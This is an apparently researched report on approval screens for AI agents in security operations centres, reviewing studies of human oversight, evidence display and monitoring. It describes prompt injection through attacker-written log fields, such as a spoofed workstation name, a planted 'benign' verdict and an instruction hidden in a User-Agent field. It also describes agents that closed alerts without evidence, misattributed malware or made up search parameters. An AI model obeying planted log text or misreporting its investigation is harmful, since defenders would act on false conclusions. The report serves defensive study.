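An older design, described in *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023), makes a false value harder to introduce. The model writes the name of a field wherever it would normally write a value. A parser, a program that reads structured data, then inserts the value from the source and links it to that source. In the PAYROLL case, the model would write "a failed logon from [workstation name]" and the parser would insert LEET. An attacker could still get the model to type PAYROLL as an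 ordinary word, but the screen could mark any machine name that has no link.

In 20 basketball reports, more than 99 per cent of the model's references pointed to the right field. A simple program that searched the finished text for matching values was right only 35 to 46 per cent of the time. Sixty people checked summaries 20 per cent faster with the links than without them, but were no better at finding errors. The words around a correctly linked value can also be wrong. In "a legitimate logon from LEET", the link for "LEET" would be correct even if the logon was not legitimate.

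A link can lead to genuine evidence that doesn't concern the computer under investigation. In one of Banstola and colleagues' tickets, the alert's reference section linked to information about a known piece of malware. The agent looked up that malware and reported it as though it were on the computer. A link from the claim would have opened a genuine page about the malware, so the screen also needs to show which computer, if any, each piece of evidence concerns.

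An approval screen might link to evidence only for the claims on which the action depends, such as which machine was involved and what happened on it, because too many links can clutter the screen. In *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026), 26 researchers used an interface that matched individual claims to evidence in scientific papers and pointed out claims that were unsupported or missing. They trusted the model less than they did with ordinary citations, but relied on its text just as much. Many found the extra detail helpful in principle but cluttered.

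### Comparing values without a model

Software can make some comparisons before the approver starts reading. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, tested this on 64 cases from the saved logs of agents in a simulated bank. They asked which earlier records contained a given value, such as an account number, and which of those records the agent had cited. The agents cited records by short labels such as "in-3", and the researchers sometimes withheld the table that matched labels to records.

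Without the table, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found every earlier appearance of the value. In 28 cases, though, it needed the table to identify the cited record, and in 26 of those it gave an answer that the evidence couldn't support. Twenty-two of those 26 guesses were right. With the table, it gave a correct, supported answer in 24 of the 28 cases. A simple program that matched text and looked up labels gave the justified answer in all 64 cases, including those where that answer was that the evidence was insufficient.

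The program's perfect score is less impressive because similar mechanical rules produced the answer key. Still, the result shows that this kind of check doesn't need a model, and that a plausible citation from a model may be a guess. A SOC should therefore store the link between each label and its record when the agent runs, since nobody can reliably reconstruct it afterwards.

The software has to compare each of the model's claims with the corresponding field in the logon record. If it only searched the whole record for "PAYROLL", it would find the word, because the attacker typed it into the account name. It would also find the false address, 1.3.3.7, and would report that the record supports both false values. The model can enter its claims in named boxes for the workstation, address and account, so that the software can check each box against the right field.

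Differences in format can cause false warnings. One computer may appear under a short name in one log, a full network name in another and an address in a third. The software has to convert these to a common form before comparing them. If it flags harmless differences on most alerts, approvers will probably learn to ignore the warning, as they might with the "uninspectable" label in Weng's prototype.

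### Who could have written each field?

A summary can match a record that is itself false. The PAYROLL record concerns a logon by NTLM, an older Windows method in which the logon request includes a workstation name. In *Why don't I see the workstation name in logon events?*, an archived post on Microsoft's website, Eric warns that this name can be spoofed and that some hacking tools fill it in improperly. LEET could therefore be false too. The mismatch is a good reason not to isolate PAYROLL, but it doesn't justify isolating LEET.

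A label beside each field can show the approver whether the sender could have written its contents. "Sender could write this" would suit the workstation, account name and domain, while "our server recorded this" would suit the time and the reason for failure. For other logs, Pandey and Bhujang's list of fields that attackers can write is a starting point: browser identification, requested web addresses, submitted data, domain-name lookups, attempted user names and raw messages. Each SOC would have to check which of these fields reach its log system, as Seymour did at one company for the AI Village poster.

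The labels should depend on where a value came from, not on what it contains, because otherwise an attacker could write text that gets a better label. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for protecting an agent's long-term memory, explicitly assumes this rule. Its confirmation screen has one zone for facts that trusted software has authenticated and a separate, marked zone for untrusted text. Its security proofs also assume that people accept a summary only after checking it against the sources on display. People may not do this in practice, since Bono's analysts had the evidence one click away and still accepted many false verdicts.

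Labels also become less useful if they appear everywhere. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), which compares how agent systems label data, reports that strict tracking of untrusted data often labels too much data as untrusted. In a SOC, nearly every log has some field that an outsider can fill, so the label would be more useful beside the field that supports the recommendation than across the whole record.

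### What the action changes

The approver also needs to know what the action would do. If the AI recommends isolating a machine, the screen would show that the machine would go from connected to disconnected, list the services that depend on it, and give the command that reverses the change. The security product can supply the machine's current state, and the organisation's inventory should list the services. Seeing these effects can help the approver spot a response that is out of proportion, even when the evidence is sound.

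*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* describes an approval screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, that shows how a request relates to the policy, earlier actions and their combined consequence. A version for a SOC would add dependent systems and undo instructions.

Undoing an action doesn't always undo its effects. Releasing PAYROLL from isolation would restore its connection but might not restart an interrupted pay run. Reopening an alert changes its status back, but the intruder has had more time to act while it was closed. The list of dependent services may also be out of date, and an approver who sees no services listed could wrongly assume that disconnecting the machine is harmless.

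### Missing evidence

The screen needs a separate place for gaps in the evidence because Tsegai and colleagues found that agents tend to treat an empty search as a sign that nothing happened. *SoK* (2026), a review of how intrusion detection systems reason about time, explains the error with a missing logon record. The missing record doesn't show that there was no logon, though an investigator can't conclude that there was one without the record or other evidence.

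The screen should therefore distinguish three situations:

- The agent searched a working log source and found no matching records.
- The search failed, or the source had stopped sending data.
- The agent didn't search.

The search tool can report which one applies, along with the machine and period covered. Yun and colleagues recommend a similar distinction between an empty result, an absent field and insufficient evidence. *SoK* also suggests keeping the assumptions behind a conclusion with the record identifiers. For example, a conclusion about the order of events on two computers assumes that their clocks agree closely enough.

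Analysts may remove this information when it appears only in the model's prose. In Banstola and colleagues' study, analysts deleted the agent's stated uncertainty from 26 of 108 tickets before filing the report. They often had good reason, because they knew some odd-looking traffic was normal for students. But the next reader would see a firm conclusion without the original doubt. If the software stored the uncertainty separately, analysts could explain it without deleting it.

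Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues likewise say that people reviewing an agent's work need to see what it searched for but didn't find, and which sources it didn't investigate. The SOC could list the searches it normally expects for that type of alert and show which ones the agent didn't run, since a list of everything the agent could have searched would be endless.

### Where to put the model's text

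The model's explanation is still useful because it can connect events that look unrelated and suggest what to check next. Yun and colleagues recommend keeping generated explanations identifiable as such. An approval screen can do this by putting the explanation in a separate box labeled "unverified", even when every value in it matches a record, because a match doesn't confirm the model's interpretation of the values.

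Placing the box after the evidence lets the approver form a view before reading the model's. None of the studies of evidence displays described here tested that order. HANSEL's users read the agent's answer first, and in 54 of 56 trials they went straight from it to the evidence.

There is a reasonable case for the usual order, because a reader who doesn't know the proposed explanation may not know which fields matter. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies, participants felt lost when a display separated results from the agent's process. But they also justified accepting wrong answers by saying the process looked reasonable. The final design helped people find errors faster but didn't meaningfully improve accuracy, and people who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. A compromise is to show the requested action first, in one line generated by software, then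 the evidence, and then the model's reasons.

### The PAYROLL screen

The screen below applies all seven elements to the PAYROLL case. The record and summary come from LevelBlue's demonstration, while the isolation request, the pay run and the list of searches are hypothetical. "(!)" marks a difference. A real screen would show the planted text in full.

```
ACTION            Isolate PAYROLL
  Now             Connected
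  After approval  Disconnected
  Dependents      Tonight's pay run
  Undo            Release from isolation, then restart the pay run

SOURCE RECORD     Failed logon, event 4625, 10/08/2025 13:37:00

  Field           Log store              Summary            Written by
  Workstation     LEET                   PAYROLL       (!)  Sender
  Source address  127.0.0.1              1.3.3.7       (!)  Our server
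  Account name    Administrator          Administrator (!)  Sender
                  + [planted text]
  Account domain  [planted text]         None          (!)  Sender
  Failure reason  Bad name or password   Same               Our server

TARGET CHECK      PAYROLL is not the workstation in this record.
                  The name appears only in "Account name" (sender).

NOT SEARCHED      PAYROLL's own logs
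                  Other logon attempts from LEET

MODEL'S TEXT      UNVERIFIED
                  Failed network logon from PAYROLL as Administrator.
```

The mismatch appears without any judgement by a model:

1. The software looks up the device ID from the isolation request in the inventory and finds the name PAYROLL.
2. It takes the logon event's identifier from the alert and fetches the event from the log store.
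3. A parser reads LEET from the workstation field.
4. A text comparison finds that LEET and PAYROLL differ.

The model supplies the values in the "Summary" column, which are the values being tested. Even if the model left them blank, or entered LEET while asking to isolate PAYROLL, the target check would show that the machine in the request differs from the one in the record.

An approver who saw this screen would have a strong reason to reject the isolation and treat the planted text as a sign of an attack. Finding the attacker would take more work, because the sender could have invented LEET, and 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses for itself, doesn't identify another machine on the network.

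The attacker could also defeat the comparison by entering PAYROLL as the workstation name. The record, summary and request would then agree, and the approver's only warnings would be the "Sender" label and the missing searches. The screen should therefore mark a matching value "Same as record", which is accurate, instead of using a green tick or the word "verified".

### A screen for closing an alert

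The software often has fewer values to compare when the AI proposes a closure. The false summary in Pandey and Bhujang's SQL injection example contains no wrong machine name or address, so comparing values like those in the PAYROLL screen would reveal no mismatch.

The next screen uses that summary and the web request behind it. The alert's status and the searches are hypothetical.

```
ACTION            Close alert: possible SQL injection
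  Now             Open, no classification
  After approval  Resolved, FalsePositive
  Undo            Reopen the alert (nothing will prompt you to)

SOURCE RECORD     Web request

  Field           Log store                          Written by
  Web address     [database commands]                Sender
                  [imitation end of log]
                  [planted verdict]

CLAIMS            "Classified as benign"
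                  Alert's classification field: empty
                  "Benign" appears only in: web address (sender)

                  "Routine traffic"
                  Supporting field: none given

SEARCHES          Other requests from this sender: not searched
                  Database activity at that time: log not available

MODEL'S TEXT      UNVERIFIED
                  Routine traffic. Recommends closure.
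```

The web address is the most useful part, because an analyst would probably recognise the database commands in it at once. The software can also trace the word "benign" to text that the sender wrote and show that the alert has no classification. For the claim about routine traffic, it can only report that the model cited no supporting field. Pandey and Bhujang recommend requiring the model to cite specific fields for any benign judgement, which would make that omission visible.

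The database activity entry shows the approver that nobody yet knows whether the command ran. An approver who concluded that the attempt probably failed would be guessing, and could ask for the missing log before closing the alert.

An intruder's cover story is harder to detect. Suppose an intruder runs a command that includes a maintenance ticket number, as some of the texts in Canale's tests do, and the summary cites that number and describes the activity as "authorised maintenance". Comparing the summary with the command would reveal no error, because the ticket numbers match. The label would show the approver that whoever ran the command could have written the ticket number.

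The software could then look up the ticket in the organisation's ticketing system and show who opened it, which machines it covers and when the work was due. If the number is invented or belongs to a job on another server, the approver can see that without judging whether the summary is convincing. If the intruder has copied the number of a genuine job on the same machine, the lookup will support the false story, and the approver will need to call the person doing the work. Honest employees sometimes leave notes without a ticket number, so this check would delay some harmless closures.

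## Do people decide better when they see the evidence?

People usually decide better when they see the evidence, provided they can check the claim against it quickly. In the experiments so far, most of the benefit came from giving people information they had lacked. Arranging the same information better made people faster but hasn't clearly made them more accurate, and in one study it made them more confident in wrong answers. No published experiment appears to have varied the source records that security analysts see alongside true and false summaries.

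### The Cumulative Consent Ledger

The most direct test of an approval screen is in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, by Hossain and colleagues. In their example, a user asks an agent to reconcile suppliers' invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. Instructions planted in one supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has allowed both the tool and the recipient, and the file name is ordinary. The request breaks the user's rule only because of what the agent put in the file several steps earlier.

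Hossain and colleagues designed the Cumulative Consent Ledger to expose such cases. It follows four principles:

1. Restate the user's intent. The screen quotes the original restriction word for word.
2. Bind the review to the exact action. The tool, file and recipient come from a record of the agent's calls, and the software checks again if they change.
3. Compose the consequence. One statement describes what the pending action and the earlier steps would do together.
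4. Keep every claim checkable. Each consequence links to the events behind it, and gaps in the evidence appear as gaps.

For the invoices, the reviewer reads in the statement that the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows" and would go to the auditor. The statement doesn't describe this as a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare it with "summary totals only" and decide.

The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four screens. The first gave a short description of the action, as conventional prompts do. The second added the exact details of the request, and the third added the user's restriction and a full chronological log of events. The fourth was the Ledger, which contained the same facts as the third. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about actions that broke the user's rule, for a total of 960 decisions.

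| Screen | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| With exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| With restriction and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Volunteers approved 66 of 120 unsafe actions with the conventional prompt and 29 with the Ledger. Approvals fell by 27 with the added information and by another 10 with the better arrangement.

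Hossain and colleagues estimate that the Ledger lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, after adjusting for task type, task length and trial order. The 95 per cent interval runs from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8, so the Ledger's arrangement may have helped a great deal or not at all. They give no interval for the 22.5-point fall between the conventional prompt and the log, but one of similar width would exclude zero. They describe their analysis as exploratory and didn't register it in advance.

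Even the larger fall doesn't isolate the effect of evidence, because the third screen added the user's restriction and the event log together. Some volunteers may have rejected more unsafe actions because they could now read the restriction.

The Ledger did not reduce unsafe approvals when a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 such actions with the log and 7 of 30 with the Ledger. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to convey such a chain, and suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step account.

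### From invoices to intrusions

The volunteers had better evidence than an analyst can count on. A trusted recorder, which the attacker couldn't alter, captured the agent's calls and their effects, and the statements about consequences were always correct. In a separate test without people, the software that works out those consequences flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported too little evidence for six. SOCs often have gaps in their logs, and with part of the event record missing, the software caught only 63.8 per cent of the violations that depended on earlier steps, compared with 86.2 per cent with a complete record.

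A wrong statement would look just as authoritative on the screen as a correct one. Hossain and colleagues therefore call for a study that measures whether reviewers catch deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries. That study would be much closer to the PAYROLL case.

The volunteers also made a different kind of judgement from an analyst's. They compared an action with a written rule, and could plainly see, for example, that raw rows aren't summary totals. An analyst has no such rule for deciding whether a computer is compromised. Comparing LEET in the record with PAYROLL in the summary is similar to the volunteers' task, so the results probably apply best to wrong names and addresses. They are less useful for a cover story, where the analyst has to decide whether a strange command really was maintenance.

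Half of the volunteers' decisions involved an unsafe action. An analyst who sees a false summary only once in a few hundred approvals may look less carefully than the volunteers did.

### Faster and surer, but no better at finding errors

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. All three used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and keeps a log of its steps with screenshots.

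In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three worked out the correct answer.

The second study compared three ways to summarise the agent's work: a flowchart of its steps, a paragraph with links to screenshots, and a "specification" that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants noticed 39 per cent of the time with the flowchart, 52 per cent with the linked paragraph and 65 per cent with the specification. Each type of summary had its own tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain part of the gap.

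For the third study, the researchers added the specification to the agent's full log. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unclear, and a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a mark took the participant to the relevant text or screenshot. The comparison screen had the log and screenshots without these aids. With each screen, participants judged four answers, two of which were wrong.

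| | Ordinary log | New screen |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

With so few participants, the intervals for accuracy and time both include the possibility of no effect, and the interval for confidence only just excludes it. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each screen, and that the small rise in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that people rejected when they used the ordinary log.

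The ticks may explain the misplaced confidence. The researchers assigned them by hand from the agent's own log, so a requirement wrongly recorded as complete in the log got a green tick. Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced differences in their accuracy.

These results broadly fit the Ledger study. In both cases, reorganising the same facts saved time without clearly improving accuracy, and HANSEL's users showed much the same pattern. The large improvement in the Ledger study was between a screen with little information and one with more, a comparison that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues didn't make.

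The two studies differ on confidence. Hossain and colleagues measured it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. The score was 0.143 for the Ledger and 0.164 for the log, so the confidence of the Ledger's users matched the outcomes slightly better. The Ledger showed only true statements, while the green ticks repeated the agent's mistakes. A screen that is easy to read may make people more confident in what it shows, whether or not it is true.

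### The cost of checking

Earlier research on AI explanations suggests why some evidence helps and some doesn't. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. In a simplified form, checking is worthwhile when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, d the chance that a check reveals this, L the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and c the cost of the check. Suppose an analyst expects one summary in 100 to be false, a check catches nine false summaries in ten, and a wrong isolation wastes 200 minutes of people's time. The check is then worth 1.8 minutes. The analyst should read a record that takes 15 seconds but has little reason to spend ten minutes searching the logs.

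Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their argument in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find the true exit of a maze. An AI suggested one of four exits and was right 80 per cent of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route to that exit highlighted, and when the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. On small and medium mazes, people accepted wrong suggestions about as often with the route as without it. On the largest mazes, they accepted fewer when they saw the route, because following a line is much easier than solving a 50-by-50 maze. In other experiments in the series, people relied less on wrong suggestions when the explanation was easier to follow or a correct answer paid more.

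Errors in the mazes were unusually easy to see because the line went through a wall. An error in a log summary is not that visible unless the screen shows the recorded value beside the claimed one. If an intruder's cover story appears in both the record and the summary, reading the record takes little effort (c is low in the formula) but also reveals little (d is low).

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) reviewed 29 earlier results and reached a similar conclusion. People clearly did better with the AI's explanations than either people or the AI did alone in only five of the results, and in all five the explanation let people verify the answer. In most of the others, the explanation described how the AI had reached its answer, for example by highlighting influential words. Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, so the pattern suggests that verification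 helps but doesn't test it.

They also point out that some answers are easier to verify than others. A valid route proves that a maze has a way out, but a route that hits a wall doesn't prove there isn't one. Similarly, one log entry can show that an attack happened, but no single entry can show that none did. Checking a closure may therefore take more work than checking a containment action.

This could help explain why false reassurance was so effective in Bono's phishing trial. Given the error rates and points Bono had announced, accepting a verdict without checking it would lose an analyst an average of 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 points if the verdict was "harmless" and 0.20 × 1 = 0.2 if it was "malicious". On points alone, analysts had equal reason to check both. But "harmless" verdicts take more work to check, because one suspicious link can confirm that an email is malicious, whereas clearing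 it means examining everything. Alternatively, analysts may have focused on the higher accuracy of "harmless" verdicts and given too little weight to the larger penalty for missing a malicious email. The trial can't separate these explanations.

### What recent studies add

Studies of language models since 2025 broadly support the idea that easy verification helps. In a preregistered experiment, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from an imaginary assistant. The answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

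| Shown with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers, while sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, which is what an approval screen should do. Based on the last row, a fluent explanation may undo most of that benefit, although the data don't establish an interaction between explanations and sources.

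The sources were genuine and mostly relevant, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the assistant was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly only 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who had sources but opened none. People who open sources may be more careful anyway, so reading the sources may not explain the whole difference.

People look at evidence more often when it is already on the page. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to judge an AI's verdicts on factual claims. The same screen had two evidence documents in boxes, and participants could open each with one click. Sixty-four per cent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. In an early pilot, some participants focused so much on the evidence that they ignored the AI, and the researchers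 changed the task to make them consider it.

People opened less of the evidence when they were given a written explanation. Without one, 83 per cent opened all of it, compared with 55 and 57 per cent for the two kinds of explanation tested. This gives some support to showing the records before the model's text, and Kim and colleagues also suggest placing sources above explanations. But Warren and colleagues found no difference between the groups in how often people relied on the AI. Across all groups, people used its wrong verdicts 35.7 per cent of the time. Everyone could open the evidence, so the experiment doesn't show how many more wrong verdicts people would have used without it.

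People can open evidence without checking it properly. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87 per cent of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, yet some still relied too much on a chatbot, and some used the chatbot to verify its own answer. *VArify* (2026) cites an experiment in which specialists in knowledge graphs (networks of linked facts) trusted wrong answers too much when they came with helpful-looking visualisations. An impressive display of evidence can make a false claim more believable, so approvers need to be able to spot a mistake from the recorded values on the approval screen.

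Better-written justifications probably won't solve this. *Justified or Just Convincing* (2026) proposes a score for how well a model's justifications help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Its results indicate that raising the score requires relevant information from outside the model.

One small security study is harder to fit into this account. Rajhans, who works at Palo Alto Networks, had 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students sort simulated alerts with four kinds of explanation. Participants were right 71 per cent of the time with a short written reason and 82 per cent with a confidence bar and an optional written reason, even though the second screen added no source records. Rajhans doesn't report results separately for right and wrong recommendations, so the higher score may not mean that people caught more of the AI's errors.

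### An experiment for a SOC

A useful experiment would give working analysts realistic alerts. Each alert would have one fixed set of source records and two summaries, one true and one false, that recommend different actions. Different analysts would see different summaries of the same alert, so a few unusually hard alerts couldn't distort the result. The false summaries should include some that name the wrong machine, some that omit an attack, some that present a cover story, and some that misread records containing no planted text. Some false summaries should recommend containment and others closure.

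The researchers would assign each analyst to one of five screens:

| Screen | Model summary | Source records | Differences marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | None | No |
| B | Yes | Behind a link | No |
| C | Yes | Beside the summary | No |
| D | Yes | Beside the summary | Yes |
| E | None | On the screen | No |

All five screens would show the exact action. Comparing A with C would measure the value of the records, and comparing B with C would show whether saving a click matters. D would test the automatic comparison of values. E would show how well analysts do without the model's account, much as Bono's control group did. Bono's trial had no equivalent of screen A, because every analyst could open the emails.

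The study would mainly measure the share of false recommendations that analysts approve and the share of sound ones they reject, separately for containment and closure. The researchers should also record how long analysts take, how confident they are and which records they open. On screen D, the software should occasionally mark a false value as a match, to test whether analysts notice when the checking tool is wrong.

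Most of the summaries in an experiment would have to be true, because analysts who expect many false ones will check more than they do at work. Bono put two wrong verdicts in each queue of 25 emails. An experiment would need about 90 decisions on false summaries for each screen to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in false approvals from 46 to 26 per cent. With two such decisions per analyst, that means 45 analysts per screen and 225 in all, or somewhat more because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. Bono recruited 167. Detecting a gain as small as the Ledger's, from 32.5 to 24.2 per cent, would take about 450 decisions on false summaries per screen, whereas Hossain and colleagues had 120, from 20 people.

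Replayed alerts would suit such an experiment better than live ones, since nobody should plant false closures in a working SOC. Banstola and colleagues found controlled experiments unworkable in the university SOC they studied. In their records, analysts reused the agent's text in most tickets but agreed with its verdict in only 67 per cent, which suggests that researchers should measure the decision as well as the report.

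If analysts miss false summaries mainly because checking takes effort, they should catch more with screen C than with screen B, even though both offer the same records. Screen D should help most when the summary names the wrong machine and least when the summary's cover story also appears in the record. If analysts approve as many false recommendations with C as with A, adding records to the screen won't be enough to improve their decisions, however accurately the software displays them.

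## Who chooses the records, and can the records themselves mislead?

Software should choose the records, using queries that the SOC wrote before the alert arrived. If the model chooses, it can support a false conclusion with records that are all genuine. Even a fair selection can mislead if it lacks the decisive event or contains content the attacker wrote. The screen can't remove these risks, but it can show the approver where the evidence is weak.

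### Genuine records, one-sided selection

Suppose the web server in the SQL injection example received 4,118 requests from one address in half an hour, and three of them contained database commands. A model that has classified the traffic as routine might attach five ordinary requests as evidence. All five would match the log store exactly, so comparing the values would reveal no discrepancy.

*Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) lists presenting genuine evidence in a misleading context among the ways to attack a digital investigation. In its example, a suspect plants a real receipt to build a false alibi. In a SOC, a misled model can create such a context by itself.

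The best available answer is for the SOC to set the queries for each type of alert in advance. For a failed logon, they might fetch other attempts from the same address, successful logons to the same account in the next hour, and programs that started on the target machine. Software runs these queries when the detection rule fires, before the model reads anything, so planted text can't cancel them. The software then shows the results whether or not the model mentions them.

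Published systems fix only part of the record selection in advance. Wei and colleagues gave CORTEX a set procedure for each of seven alert types, but a model decides which type an alert belongs to. A SOC could let the detection rule decide that instead. In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026), every investigation starts with one fixed query that counts the events and lists the busiest addresses. A model then chooses up to four prepared queries, may write one of its own, and searches the text logs for keywords.

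Eilertsen and colleagues ran four models 100 times each on web server logs from an attack and 100 times each on logs from a quiet period. With only the alert and the fixed overview, no run identified the attack. With the further queries, the models identified it in 81 to 100 per cent of runs. On the quiet period, GPT-5-mini answered "uncertain" every time. The experiment covered one attack, the prompt named repeated login failures as a sign to look for, and the logs contained no planted text. The results show that a fixed overview can contain too little information for a decision, so a SOC's fixed queries need to return more than a count of events.

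Fixed queries also have weaknesses. Each needs a value to search for, and if that value comes from a field an attacker can write, the attacker chooses what the SOC investigates. For example, a query for all activity on "the workstation named in the record" would search for whatever name the attacker entered. The query should use a value that the organisation's own server recorded, where one exists. An intruder who learns the queries can also avoid them by acting outside their time range. No fixed list of queries anticipates every attack, so the model should still be able to add records, which the screen can show in a separate group headed "Added by the model".

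### The Blind Sentinel

Many summary tools select records by similarity. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software finds the stored excerpts that most resemble the analyst's question and gives the model only those. An attacker can write text that resembles the question so that the software selects it.

Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* tested whether an instruction hidden in logs could change such a tool's summary of them. The testers put the instruction in a web request's User-Agent field, telling the model to give the attacker's email address as the contact for the incident. The analyst's question was about login anomalies and directory traversal, meaning requests that try to reach files outside a website's own folder. The testers varied the number of log entries and planted the instruction once, repeatedly, or once in wording that resembled a security event. They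 ran five small open models under all nine conditions, for 2,250 runs in total.

The attack succeeded in 362 runs, or 16.1 per cent. The table shows the success rate in each condition.

| Log entries | Planted once | Planted repeatedly | Disguised as a security event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60.4% | 13.6% | 55.6% |
| 50 | 0% | 14.0% | 0% (never retrieved) |
| 100 | 0% (never retrieved) | 1.2% | 0% |

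Two of the conditions with 10 entries account for 290 of the 362 successes. Qwen 2.5 7B followed the instruction in every run of both conditions, while Mistral 7B followed it in 90 per cent of runs in one and 98 per cent in the other. Phi-3 Mini followed it in 2.4 per cent of runs across all nine conditions.

Narrow retrieval can therefore help the attacker. Analysts filter logs to remove noise, but planted text has less to compete with in a small set of highly relevant entries. Small organisations and quiet periods produce small sets even without filtering. Emerging Evaluations Project warns against treating a large volume of logs as a defence, because many workflows cut the logs down before the model reads them.

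In the two conditions marked "never retrieved", the model never received the instruction, so it couldn't follow it. This gives an approver little reassurance, because the model also never received the entry that revealed the attacker.

The exact percentages matter less because the models were small and the prompt didn't warn them about untrusted text. Wherever the report describes retrieval, the tool fetched the planted entry either every time or never, so each condition may have used only one arrangement of logs. That might explain why the disguised entry reached the model when there were 100 entries but not when there were 50.

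### When the evidence is that nothing was found

Because no single record can rule out an attack, a closure usually rests on searches that found nothing else.

An approver who knows only that the agent found nothing and wants to close the alert may learn almost nothing about whether the attack is real. In tests by Tsegai and colleagues, five agent designs made 1,125 investigations of attack alerts and dismissed the alert in 211 of them (18.8 per cent) without retrieving a single record. They did the same in 937 of the 5,110 investigations of harmless alerts (18.3 per cent), so this outcome was about equally common whether or not there was an attack.

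More searching didn't reliably help. One design, which uses each result to choose its next search, escalated 86.5 per cent of attack alerts when every search returned something, but only 11.9 per cent after two searches returned nothing. Yet 199 of the 225 attack alerts were escalated by at least one of the five designs, all using the same model and logs. So most of the attacks that any one design missed were detectable with the tools it had.

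A screen that proposes closure should therefore list not only the searches, their periods and any missing sources, but also how many matching records the model didn't read. For the SQL injection alert, with hypothetical searches, it might look like this:

```
CLAIM    "No other suspicious activity"

SEARCH                           PERIOD         MATCHED   MODEL READ
Requests from this sender        13:10-13:40      4,118            5
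Logons to the web server         13:10-13:40          0            0
Programs started on the server   Not run
Database activity                No data since 09:40
```

The last column shows that the claim is based on five of 4,118 requests. The column matters because tools often limit what a model receives. Eilertsen and colleagues capped each query at five rows, which keeps the prompt short but could hide thousands of matches.

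The software should take the query from the log system's own record of what ran. In some of the tests by Breitinger and colleagues, the model made up incorrect search parameters, and the server returned everything unfiltered instead of reporting an error. The useful results were then hard to find among the rest. A summary of that search could describe a narrow query even though the server had applied no filter.

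Tsegai and colleagues' improved system allows a dismissal only if the agent has positive evidence that the activity was harmless or has investigated thoroughly enough to justify closing the alert. The SOC's fixed queries can serve as a minimum standard for a thorough investigation.

### Choices the agent didn't mention

Agents also make unreported choices that change the result. An agent might search only one of three servers, or discard a group of entries as noise, and not say so in its summary.

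Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, studied such choices in software engineering. In one of their examples, an agent drops incomplete records from an analysis, which changes the population that the result describes. Their benchmark, AgentMonBench, tests whether a monitor (a language model that reviews an agent's work) can find the choice and point to evidence of it. It has three sets of 100 examples:

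- In SpecGAP, the researchers deleted requirements from a task description, and the monitor had to find where the code settled questions that the description now left open.
- In SilentSwap, they made five changes to each program that contradicted its documentation but still passed its existing tests.
- FeedbackTrace uses real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done. The monitor sees only what came before the objection.

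FeedbackTrace comes closest to an approver's position. Given the full record of each session, the eight models tested cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34 to 55 per cent of sessions. Sun and colleagues then used ordinary code to group each request with the actions and replies that followed it, keeping links to the originals, which raised the range to 37 to 61 per cent. Without this grouping, the average for three of the models fell from 66.7 per cent in the shortest third of sessions to 42.2 per cent in the longest third.

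These scores don't count false alarms, and coding sessions differ from alert investigations. Still, a SOC that relied on a second model to find undisclosed choices would probably miss many of them. Checking the queries with ordinary software is simpler, because most choices in an alert investigation appear there as parameters, such as the period, the machines and the filters. If the SOC normally searches 24 hours of records for this type of alert and the agent searched ten minutes, the screen can mark the difference.

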